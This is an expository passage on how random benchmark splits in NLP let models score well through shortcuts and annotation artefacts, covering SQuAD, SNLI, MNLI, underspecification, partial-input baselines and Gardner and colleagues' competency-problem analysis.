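# How random benchmark splits let shortcuts pass, and what behavioural test suites such as CheckList add

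## Benchmarks, held-out scores and the tasks they measured

In research on language models, a benchmark is a fixed collection of examples with known answers, used to compare models. For years the usual score was a model's accuracy on examples that were not in its training data but came from the same source. A model can score well on this measure and still make very elementary mistakes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It scored 93.2 out of 100 on SQuAD, a well-known benchmark of questions about short passages. But when given the passage "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and asked "Who is not an actor?", the model answered "Mark". It also failed every other question of that pattern.

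The question about Aaron and Mark came from a set of tests that Ribeiro and colleagues wrote with CheckList, their method for checking one language skill at a time. Both results are sound. They differ because the questions come from different sources, which is a result of how people make benchmarks.

### How a benchmark is made

SQuAD is a typical case. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia and took 23,215 paragraphs from them. They paid online crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. They then split the articles at random, with 80% for training, 10% for development (checking and adjusting a system while building it) and 10% for testing. Each article went entirely into one part, so a model is not trained on the test paragraphs. But all three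 parts share the same website, instructions and pool of workers.

Potts summarises the evaluation routine in five steps in *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. A team creates a dataset by a single process, splits it into separate training and test sets, develops a system on the training set, measures accuracy on the test set once development is over, and reports the result as an estimate of how well the system generalises. Most of the dispute about benchmarks concerns the last step, since "generalises" can mean handling more examples of the same kind or handling the task wherever it occurs.

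On a leaderboard, teams compete by uploading their models' predictions to a website, which scores and ranks them against test answers the organisers keep secret. A team that could check its test score after every small change would end up fitting its system to the test. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, notes that reusing test data appears to invalidate the statistical guarantees of held-out testing. For this reason, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, capped entries to their leaderboard at two a day and six a month. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark.

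### Distributions and shortcuts

A distribution describes which examples can turn up and how often each kind does. SQuAD's distribution covers the questions that paid workers tend to write about Wikipedia paragraphs under one set of instructions. Two sets of examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when every example in both is a separate draw from the same distribution. Randomly dividing a dataset into training and test parts achieves this at least approximately, and researchers call the result an i.i.d. split. A model's held-out score is its accuracy, or a similar measure, on the test part.

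Held-out accuracy is the share of n test examples for which the model's answer f(x) to an input x matches the correct answer y. For test examples drawn from a distribution D, it is a statistically sound estimate of the probability that f(x) = y on a new draw from D. If that probability is 90% and n is 10,000, the typical error of the estimate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. Held-out accuracy does not guarantee any particular result on an out-of-distribution test, which uses examples from some other distribution.

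In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when position no longer gave away the answer, because it had learned to classify by position. A shortcut is a decision rule like this one, which scores well on data from the benchmark's distribution but is not the rule the task's designers intended. Many researchers call it a "heuristic". The link between position and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the dataset but a correct solution should not rely on it.

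Whether a link is spurious is partly a matter of judgement. Geirhos and colleagues also discuss image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them and fail on a cow at the beach. Grass is real evidence of cows in ordinary photographs, so relying on it is wrong only if the classifier is meant to work anywhere. They concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, gives a similar example from language datasets. Crowdworkers asked to write a contradicting sentence often insert the word "not", and a random split carries such a pattern over into the test set.

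### Four tasks and their datasets

Much of the research on shortcuts in language models concerns natural language inference (NLI). A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) from photo captions. Workers saw a caption without the photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of it, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). About 2,500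 workers produced 570,152 pairs.

Captions describe a narrow range of situations, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the exercise with ten genres of American English, from government reports to telephone conversations. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. The training data covers only five of the genres. The "matched" half of the test set comes from those five, and the "mismatched" half comes from the other five, which makes it a mild out-of-distribution test. The strongest model they trained on MNLI scored 72.3% on the matched half and 72.1% on the mismatched half. It scored only 60.7% on SNLI, whereas the same kind of model trained on SNLI scored 86.7%. The MNLI model did almost as well on new genres but much worse on a different dataset for the same task, so a good result on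 one out-of-distribution test is weak grounds for expecting a good result on another.

In sentiment analysis, a model judges the attitude a text expresses. "This was a good flight", for example, is positive. The usual dataset is SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of sentences from film reviews with human ratings. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) lists 67,000 training and 1,800 test examples for SST-2. The smaller BERT model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested on sentiment reached 92.7% accuracy on it.

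Duplicate-question detection is useful to websites where people keep asking the same thing. A model gets two questions and decides whether they have the same meaning. "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" are not duplicates, because the true answer could be yes to the first and no to the second. The standard dataset is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), from the question-and-answer site Quora, with 364,000 training pairs. BERT scored 91.1% on it. QQP is not quite i.i.d., because, as Wang and colleagues observed, the official test set has a different mix of duplicates and non-duplicates from the training set.

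SQuAD is the standard dataset for reading comprehension. A model reads a passage and a question and picks out the stretch of the passage that answers it. For example, one passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The dataset has 107,785 questions. Its main score, F1, gives partial credit when the model's answer shares words with a human answer, while the stricter "exact match" gives none. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) lists a human F1 of 91.2. The model, which could not work out who was not an actor, scored two points above that human estimate.

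### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the leaderboards of 2019 and 2020

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they used 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the surrounding text. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another. Neither kind of training needs human labels. In the second stage, fine-tuning, they added one output layer and continued training the whole network on labelled examples of a single task, which took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised cloud processors. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task. A BERT "fine-tuned on SQuAD" has therefore been pretrained on general text and then trained on SQuAD's training questions a few times over, and its held-out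 score comes from other questions written by the same pool of workers.

Wang and colleagues launched GLUE in 2018 to score models on nine language tasks, including SST-2, QQP and MNLI, and rank them by their average. By July 2019 the best model averaged 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1. GLUE also included a small hand-built diagnostic set for phenomena such as negation and quantifiers, with results published on the same website as the leaderboard. On this set, models scored 0.42 and people 0.80 on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Linzen remarks that such finer-grained results never got as much attention as the headline score.

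GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, also averaged scores across tasks, but used eight harder ones. BERT initially scored 69.0, against 89.8 for people, and Wang and colleagues expected the gaps to be hard to close. *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021) reports that RoBERTa, a better-trained BERT from Facebook, reached 84.6 in less than three months, and that T5, a much larger model from Google, reached 88.9 in less than three more. In 2020, Linzen compared T5's score with the 89.8 of untrained human annotators and argued that the jump from BERT did not reflect significant new modelling ideas. The two models differ mainly in scale. Linzen puts BERT's pretraining text at 3.3 billion words and T5's at about 130 billion.

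T5's average score on SuperGLUE combined uneven results. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the T5 paper, reports that T5 beat people by a wide margin on the benchmark's two harder reading tasks, and suggests that their scoring may favour machine answers. People made no mistakes on two other tasks, where T5 scored 94.8% on picking the likelier cause or effect of an event and 93.8% on working out whom a pronoun refers to.

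The human score is also less precise than it looks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) explains that, for the tasks SuperGLUE's makers measured themselves, crowdworkers practised on 30 examples per task, and the human score comes from the majority vote of five workers on 100 test examples. One mistake more or less changes the human score on such a task by a full point, so a gap of 0.9 points in the average means little, whichever side is ahead. Linzen adds that the comparison is arguably unfair to people, who rely on their general understanding of language, while a fine-tuned model may have seen hundreds of thousands of examples from the process that produced the test. A model passed the human average soon afterwards. The AI Index (2021), a yearly survey of the field, recorded an average of 90.3 for Microsoft's DeBERTa, but cautioned that a higher average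 does not mean a higher score on every task.

By 2020, a model could score respectably on a benchmark without being fine-tuned on it. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE that year, a little above BERT, with 32 worked examples per task. Developers now mostly test one general model directly on benchmark questions, with few or no worked examples and often without training it on the benchmark's training set. Shared distributions remain an issue because a general model's training data can still resemble the test data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) states its main finding in its title, and *Made in Hungary* (2026) describes a family of Hungarian models whose developers tested them on forum comments and news articles from the same distribution as the models' training data.

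## Why a random split cannot tell a shortcut from the intended rule

Researchers hold back test examples to catch models that have merely memorised their training data, since memorised answers don't help on new examples. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. But a shortcut still works on new examples, because it relies on a cue, such as the word "not" in a hypothesis, that is about as common in them as in the old ones.

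### From the training set to the test set

A held-out score estimates a model's expected error on P, the distribution behind the dataset. This error is written R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where ℓ is a penalty, equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one when the measure is plain accuracy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives three conditions under which the estimate is sound: the model is independent of the test data, the test examples are drawn independently from P, and there are enough of them. None of these conditions concerns how the model arrives at its answers.

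Suppose that in P some cue agrees with the correct label 95% of the time. A random split assigns examples to training or testing without regard to their content, so the cue agrees with the label in about 95% of each part. In a test set of 1,000 examples, the number where they agree will typically be within about seven of 950. A model that learns the cue will therefore score well on the test set too, even if its rule is plainly wrong about the language. In an example from Linzen, a model that relies on the word "not" would label "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping" a contradiction, although the first sentence entails the second.

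### How a rare group disappears in the total

Divide the examples into groups, and let p_g be the share of examples in group g and a_g(f) the model's accuracy within it. Overall accuracy is then the weighted sum

accuracy of f on P = Σ_g p_g × a_g(f).

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items with two possible labels, and the cue agrees with the correct label on 950 items and disagrees on 50. One model uses only the cue. Another applies the intended rule imperfectly and is right on 94% of the items in each group.

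| | Cue agrees (950 items) | Cue disagrees (50 items) | All 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 950 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 950 right (95%) |
| Intended rule | 893 right (94%) | 47 right (94%) | 940 right (94%) |

A leaderboard would rank the cue-only model first. It trails by 94 points on the 50 exceptions, but these are only 5% of the items, so the gap lowers its overall score by just 4.7 points relative to the other model. Its six-point lead on the remaining 950 items adds 5.7 points.

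A larger random test set does not help, because it only narrows the error bar. With 1,000 items, the one-point gap between the two models has a standard error of about one point, so the model that uses the intended rule would score higher by chance in about one test set in six. With 100,000 items, the standard error is a tenth of a point, and the cue-only model scores higher almost every time.

The formula also limits how low a model's accuracy on a group can be. In the worst case, all of the model's errors fall in one group. If the overall error rate is e and the group's share of the data is p, accuracy in that group can be as low as 1 − e/p, or zero if e is larger than p. An overall score of 95% is therefore compatible with any accuracy on a group that makes up 5% of the data. A score of 97.5% guarantees that the model gets at least half of that group right, and 99% guarantees 80%. A nearly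 perfect score therefore rules out some shortcuts, but never one that fails only on a group whose share of the data is smaller than the error rate. BERT scored 92.7% on film reviews, so it could have been wrong on every sentence in a group that made up one fourteenth of the data.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, produced this situation in real networks trained on images. One network had to decide whether a small red square was dark or bright. In 98% of the training and validation (development) pictures, the background had the opposite brightness, so the network could usually answer correctly from the background alone. It scored 97.5% on the 200 validation pictures, only four of which broke the pattern. On a test set with equal numbers from each group (each combination of square and background brightness),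 it scored 51.1% overall and 1.8% in its worst group. The same happened with microscope images of breast cancer from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. The network scored 99.0% in validation, 55.3% on the balanced test and 9.2% in the worst group.

Delzer and Bender set these correlations themselves and made them extreme. The damage was also smaller when the cue was harder to pick up. In a hair-colour task where the cue was the person's gender, accuracy in the worst group was 38.2%. But they left one medical dataset, of ovarian follicle images, unaltered. In it, larger follicles are usually, but not always, more mature. On an ordinary test split, the network scored 84.5% at distinguishing the stages of maturity, but only 48.1% in its worst group.

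### Four kinds of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues use pictures of stars and moons to sort the rules a model might learn into four nested sets. The widest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "call it a star if there is a white pixel", which fails because the moons have white pixels too. The second set contains only the rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these fail on new pictures of the same kind because they depend on accidents of the training pictures, which is ordinary overfitting. The third set contains only the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. There are at least three of these, since a model can go by the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, which differs because the moons were smaller than the stars. The innermost set is the intended solution, which here means going by shape.

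In this scheme, the i.i.d. test weeds out overfitting, but it cannot show whether a model is going by shape, position or pixel count, because all three rules give the same answers on every picture the test is likely to contain. An experimenter can separate them only by changing the pictures. Drawing the objects at random sizes makes pixel count unreliable, and moving them around makes position unreliable. Each change exposes only the shortcut that depends on the altered cue, so a model that passes the test with random sizes may still be going by position.

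Geirhos and colleagues want out-of-distribution tests of this sort to become standard. They say a good test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right answer, and be hard for most current models. The last condition saves effort, since most conceivable tests are uninteresting. But because the designers looked for failures, the failure rate on such a test is a poor guide to how often a model fails in general.

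More training data does not reliably solve the problem either. Geirhos and colleagues note that shortcut opportunities persist even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. Drawing a hundred times as many examples from P gives a hundred times as many exceptions, which may help a model learn them, but they are still 5% of the examples.

Which of several equally good rules a model learns depends on its architecture, the penalty it is trained to reduce and the training algorithm, as well as on the examples. The network in the toy experiment, which relied on position, was fully connected, so it treated each place in the picture as a separate input. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have used that shortcut.

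### Underspecification and the two kinds of failure

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give this situation a formal definition. A pipeline, meaning the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model, takes training data drawn from P and returns one predictor f from a set F of possible ones. Developers then check that its expected error on P, R_P(f), is low. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error. D'Amour and colleagues call the set of near-best predictors F*. With a small tolerance ε, one can write it as

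F* = { f in F : R_P(f) ≤ the lowest R_P in F + ε }.

This is harmless if all members of F* behave alike wherever people use them. But if some follow the intended rule and others follow a cue, a pipeline that measures only error on P cannot distinguish them, so it may return either kind.

One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not β and D separately. A transmission rate of 0.2 per day with an infectious period of ten days gives growth of 0.1 per day, and so does a rate of 0.6 with a period of two days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once in the first and about 1.5% in the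 second. More case counts from the same early weeks would not show which version is right, but later counts or a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best predictor on P has to use the cue. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the ink could carry information missing from the rest of the picture, and ignoring it would then have lowered the network's held-out score. But the ink would be missing in use, because doctors would be using the network to help them judge whether a lesion was cancerous, before they had marked it.

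The example with 1,000 items is structural too. The two rules give different answers on 104 items, and the cue is right on 57 of them. A model given only the two rules' answers would be right most often if it always followed the cue. The stars and moons example, however, is purely a case of underspecification. Using shape would not have lowered the network's score on P, but nothing in the data favoured shape over position.

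The two failures need different remedies. In a structural failure, the intended rule scores lower on held-out data, so someone has to change the data or accept the lower score. Under underspecification, a model can follow the intended rule without scoring lower, but the developer needs some further test or constraint to select it. To tell the two apart, D'Amour and colleagues train the same pipeline several times with different random starting points. All the resulting models should have the same defect if the failure is structural, but they may differ widely if the pipeline is underspecified.

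That check can mislead in one direction, because training may favour the same shortcut every time even where the data do not require it. In Delzer and Bender's task with the red square, the square's brightness determined the label, so the intended rule could have scored close to 100% on P, while a rule based on the background would score 98%. The network still learned the background rule, and its validation score of 97.5% is almost exactly what that rule would score.

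*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains how this can happen. A network first uses the cue to fit the large majority of examples, correctly and with confidence. Those examples then produce very little of the error that drives learning, so the network has little pressure to learn the intended features and memorises the few exceptions instead. Delzer and Bender's results fit this account: the network classified every training picture correctly, including the exceptions, but failed on nearly all new exceptions in its worst group. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) reached a similar conclusion by mathematical analysis in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They showed that training could produce a linear classifier that used the spurious feature even on easy tasks, where one would expect it to learn the intended rule.

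### What the leaderboards select for

Linzen calls the usual routine of pretraining, fine-tuning and i.i.d. testing "Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed" (PAID) evaluation, and argues that when a whole field chooses its models by these held-out scores, it favours architectures with few built-in assumptions. These architectures can absorb enormous amounts of text, and they capture the fine statistical detail of a dataset whether or not that detail holds elsewhere.

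The "pretraining-agnostic" half of the complaint is that leaderboards ignore how much text a model needed. Linzen's standard is the human learner, who can expect to meet fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. A leaderboard that reports only final accuracy puts a model that learns well from that much text at a disadvantage against one trained on a thousand times more. This matters to people who want machines to learn language as humans do, but Linzen acknowledges that it matters much less to an engineer who needs a working component. The "identically distributed" half matters to the engineer too, because a product that relies on a cue will fail its users whenever the cue is absent.

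One of Linzen's proposals is "normative evaluation", in which experts write controlled examples of how a system ought to perform the task and make them hard to solve by heuristics. These examples describe correct behaviour without reference to any model, whereas an adversarial tester usually starts from one trained model and looks for changes that make it fail. Experts cost more than crowdworkers, but Linzen expects the gain in quality to be worth it.

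The other proposal is the test-only benchmark, which developers may not use for fine-tuning. Linzen doubts that anyone can build a benchmark free of unintended regularities, and a model fine-tuned on the benchmark may learn them. The model should instead learn the task from another dataset. This prevents it from learning shortcuts directly from the benchmark, but if crowdworkers wrote both datasets under similar instructions, the same writing habits may appear in both.

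Linzen also asks for results broken down by task and linguistic phenomenon, which in the formula means publishing each a_g along with the sum. This is probably the easiest of the proposals to carry out, but someone has to choose the groups beforehand.

### What a held-out score does establish

Linzen does not want to abolish leaderboards, and there are good reasons to keep them. D'Amour and colleagues describe i.i.d. validation as a kind of contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from P. The contract holds as long as the conditions for a sound estimate are met. A company whose future inputs came from P, and for which all mistakes were equally serious, would be right to choose the cue-only model with its 95%.

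Years of reusing the same test sets seem to have done less harm than one might fear, though reuse is the obvious threat to the contract. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports that a newly built test set for SQuAD showed no evidence of overfitting to the old one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes a similar exercise with ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for image classification, in which researchers recreated the test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did 11–14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to small differences in how the two sets of images were produced. If so, P is very narrow, and even a careful attempt to draw from it again can fail.

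In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) found the same narrowness in language tasks. They compared scores on random splits with scores on new samples that any user would expect a system to handle, such as tweets from the day after the training data ended, or articles from a different newspaper. The random-split scores were too high on all seven tasks. In one task, a classifier built on BERT had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence from a book had been swapped. It eliminated about 80% of the errors that random guessing would make on a random split, but only 45% on sentences from other books.

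Rankings could change too. Removing one component from a program that labels parts of speech lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised its score on the new articles from 0.927 to 0.930. These results are consistent with the statistical guarantee, which covers only draws from P, because the new articles came from another newspaper. But they suggest that users seldom get data that the guarantee covers.

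A score of 95% therefore supports the inference that the model will be right on about 95% of new examples from P. It does not show that the model is right 95% of the time within any particular group, or that it will score 95% on a distribution Q that mixes the same groups in different shares q_g. Its accuracy on Q is Σ_g q_g × a_g(f), so if half the examples went against the cue, the cue-only model would fall to 50% while the intended rule stayed at 94%. The score also does not show that the model uses the intended rule, because any rule that makes as few mistakes on P would score the same.

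*The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats these further conclusions as separate inferences that need their own evidence. Expecting the same score on other benchmarks requires evidence that performance is stable across related problems and distributions. Claiming that a model can do image classification or language inference requires evidence that the dataset represents the task. Testing on more items from P does not provide either kind of evidence.

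Some researchers have tried to make existing datasets more informative by splitting them differently. Søgaard and colleagues put the longest sentences in the test set, or chose test examples as unlike the training examples as possible. Scores on these splits were generally closer than random-split scores to those on new data, but the second method was still too optimistic on four of seven tasks. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library with 31 ways of splitting a dataset, describes random splitting as still the default. In its toy example, a classifier that scores 98% on a random split scores between 59% and 91% on five harder ones. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that no split is right for every purpose.

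Any split, however, can only rearrange the examples a dataset already has. If 50 items in 1,000 go against a cue, a developer who knows about the cue can put all 50 in the test set. An automatic method may move unusual examples there, but they may not be the ones that go against the cue. If the dataset has no exceptions, as with the stars and moons, someone has to create them.

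## What audits of the datasets found

To look for cues in a dataset, an auditor can hide part of every example and test how well a classifier trained on the rest predicts the label. Researchers call this classifier a partial-input baseline. In natural language inference, the label describes the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, so a classifier that never sees the premise should do no better than one that always gives the most common label. When it does much better, the usual reason is an artefact, a statistical link between a simple feature and the label that comes from how people made the dataset.

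### Guessing the label from half the input

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple program on the hypotheses alone, using their words and word pairs to classify them. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched half and 52.3% on the mismatched half, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. The new genres in the mismatched half made little difference to accuracy, so most of the cues must come from how workers wrote, whatever the topic.

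Many workers found the same quick ways to write their three sentences per premise. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker made the scene vaguer for the true sentence ("at least three people"), added a purpose for the possible one (the woman wants to provide for her family), and used a negation for the false one (she is "not taking money"). Over thousands of premises, such habits tie particular words to particular labels. Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, "tall" and "because" with neutral, and "nobody" and "sleeping" with contradiction, since a sleeping person is not doing whatever the caption describes. "Cat" was also associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photos were of dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their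 example about two dogs used "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

Some of these words are enough to identify the label. Poliak and colleagues found "Nobody" in 52 SNLI hypotheses, all of them contradictions. But such words are rare. Gururangan and colleagues listed the five words most typical of SNLI contradictions, and even the most common appeared in only 3.2% of the contradictions. The 67% therefore comes from many small patterns, including sentence length. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral.

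Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten inference datasets, and on six it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses in only two of the ten, SNLI and MNLI, where the gains were largest. In another dataset, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and the bad replacements often left ungrammatical sentences, so poor grammar may have given away the label. In a third, the hypotheses were sentences like "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient". The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% there, above the best published result for a model that saw both sentences. But it is a fact about the world that experts are sentient and campaigns aren't, and Poliak and colleagues treat knowledge of such facts as a different category of bias from a crowdworker's tendency to use "nobody".

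A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a partial-input baseline scores low on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows, on synthetic and real data, that trivial patterns can be visible only in the full input. For example, a particular word in the premise may predict the label only when combined with a particular word in the hypothesis. A classifier given only one of the sentences will miss this pattern.

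Gururangan and colleagues also used their classifier to divide the test sets into "easy" examples, which it got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three strong models of the time on each part. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap of about 21 points is good evidence that the overall score overstates the models' ability. But the best model was evidently using the premise as well, because a model that merely copied the hypothesis-only classifier would have got every hard example wrong.

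### An argument task with the cues balanced

The cues seem to have mattered much more in a test of argument comprehension. Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that link the reason either to the claim or to its opposite. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised when the best of 20 training runs of BERT scored 77%, three percentage points below untrained people.

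They then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the reasons or claims, and the best run still reached 71%. The strongest single cue was again "not". In 64% of items only one of the two warrants contained it, and choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time. Adding the reason raised the best run by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% and conclude that cues account for the whole 77%. This sum is rather loose, because it combines the luckiest run from each set-up. The median run with warrants and reasons scored only 57%, lower than with warrants alone.

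Niven and Kao's balanced test set is much better evidence. For each item, they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant the right one. A rule based only on the warrants selects the same warrant in both versions, so it is right exactly once per pair and scores 50%. BERT, still trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the balanced set and never scored above 53%. Niven and Kao write that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems fair for the models they trained, but those models had only 1,210 training items, in which the cues worked, so the result does not show what BERT could have learned from better data.

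### A model of annotator bias

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose that all simple links between words and labels should count as artefacts, a radical answer to a question that neither of these audits settles. In a "competency problem", no single feature, such as the presence of a given word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. Gardner and colleagues argue that language understanding is a competency problem because context can reverse the effect of any word. For example, "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

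They then ask what happens when biased people collect data for such a problem. Suppose that, in an unbiased pool of reviews, half of those containing "amazing" are positive. Someone building a dataset draws reviews from the pool, but on meeting a negative review with "amazing" in it, rejects it with probability r and draws again. Out of 200 reviews with the word, all 100 positive ones survive, along with 100 × (1 − r) of the negative ones. The share of positive reviews among those with the word is therefore

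p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0, the share is 0.5. If the collector rejects half of the negative reviews with "amazing" (r = 0.5), the share is 1/1.5, or 0.67. With r = 1, it is 1, as with "Nobody" and contradiction (SNLI has three labels, but the idea is the same). Gardner and colleagues offer this as a rough description of the data that many kinds of bias produce, including priming by instructions, and not as a literal account of what workers do.

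To detect the bias, they use a standard test of proportions. If p̂ is the observed share of one label among the n examples that contain the word, then

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

measures how many standard errors p̂ lies from the unbiased value. For r = 0.5 and n = 100, a typical sample gives z = 0.167/0.05, or about 3.3. With n = 1,000, it gives about 10.5. Collecting ten times as much data by the same process thus makes the artefact far easier to detect, but the share of positive reviews stays at 0.67. The sampling variance of p̂ is (1 − r) / ((2 − r)²n), so p̂ typically strays from 0.67 by about 4.7 points at n = 100 and 1.5 points at n = 1,000. (The formula printed in the paper squares the whole fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² again, apparently by a slip.)

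Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, replacing 0.5 with one third because the dataset has three labels. They tested about 28,000 words at once, so they set a strict threshold, a z of about 5, to avoid false alarms. In the two-label example, a word with r = 0.5 would typically pass that threshold after about 220 appearances. A word that appeared 100,000 times would pass it if just 50.8% of those appearances had the same label. The test therefore measures how strong the evidence for a link is, rather than how useful the link would be to a model. In SNLI, it flagged many ordinary words as well as the familiar giveaways. The words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which fits the workers' habit of adding purposes.

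Gardner and colleagues tested whether such slight links affect models by giving single words to a BERT-like model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 with the lowest. On average, the probability the model gave the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. But a lone word is a very unnatural input, and they warn that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

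Their analysis also suggests two ways that might reduce artefacts. One is to hire more workers, which helps if each has different habits, because the biases then partly cancel. It does not help with habits they all pick up from the same instructions, so having 2,500 workers did not protect SNLI from the influence of the example with the two dogs. The other is to make small edits to existing examples and relabel them. Under strong simplifying assumptions, this removes single-word artefacts if the edits change the label about half the time. Nearly all the artefacts disappeared in a set of yes-or-no questions where the edits came fairly close to that rate, but they were about as strong as before in a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label.

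### Is "amazing" a spurious cue?

The weak point of the competency assumption is that "amazing" does suggest a good review. Gardner and colleagues accept this, and say that using the word makes sense if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately. They consider it a red herring only if the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that their definition treats two different links between a word and a label as the same. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label, if reviewers happen to like pizza. But changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein calls a word informative if its presence changes the probability of the label, and calls the label invariant to the word if replacing the word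 would leave the label unchanged.

Whether a word is informative about the label doesn't determine whether changing it would change the sentiment, or vice versa. Suppose reviewers write about pizza and sushi equally often, and 70% of the pizza reviews but only 30% of the sushi reviews are positive. "Pizza" is then informative, although replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change a review's sentiment. This is the classic spurious correlation, and a model that relied on it would be misled on reviews by people who preferred sushi. Now suppose that half of all reviews are positive, and that exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation. "Delicious" is then uninformative on its own, because "is delicious" and "isn't delicious" are equally common, yet swapping it for "disappointing" always reverses the sentiment.

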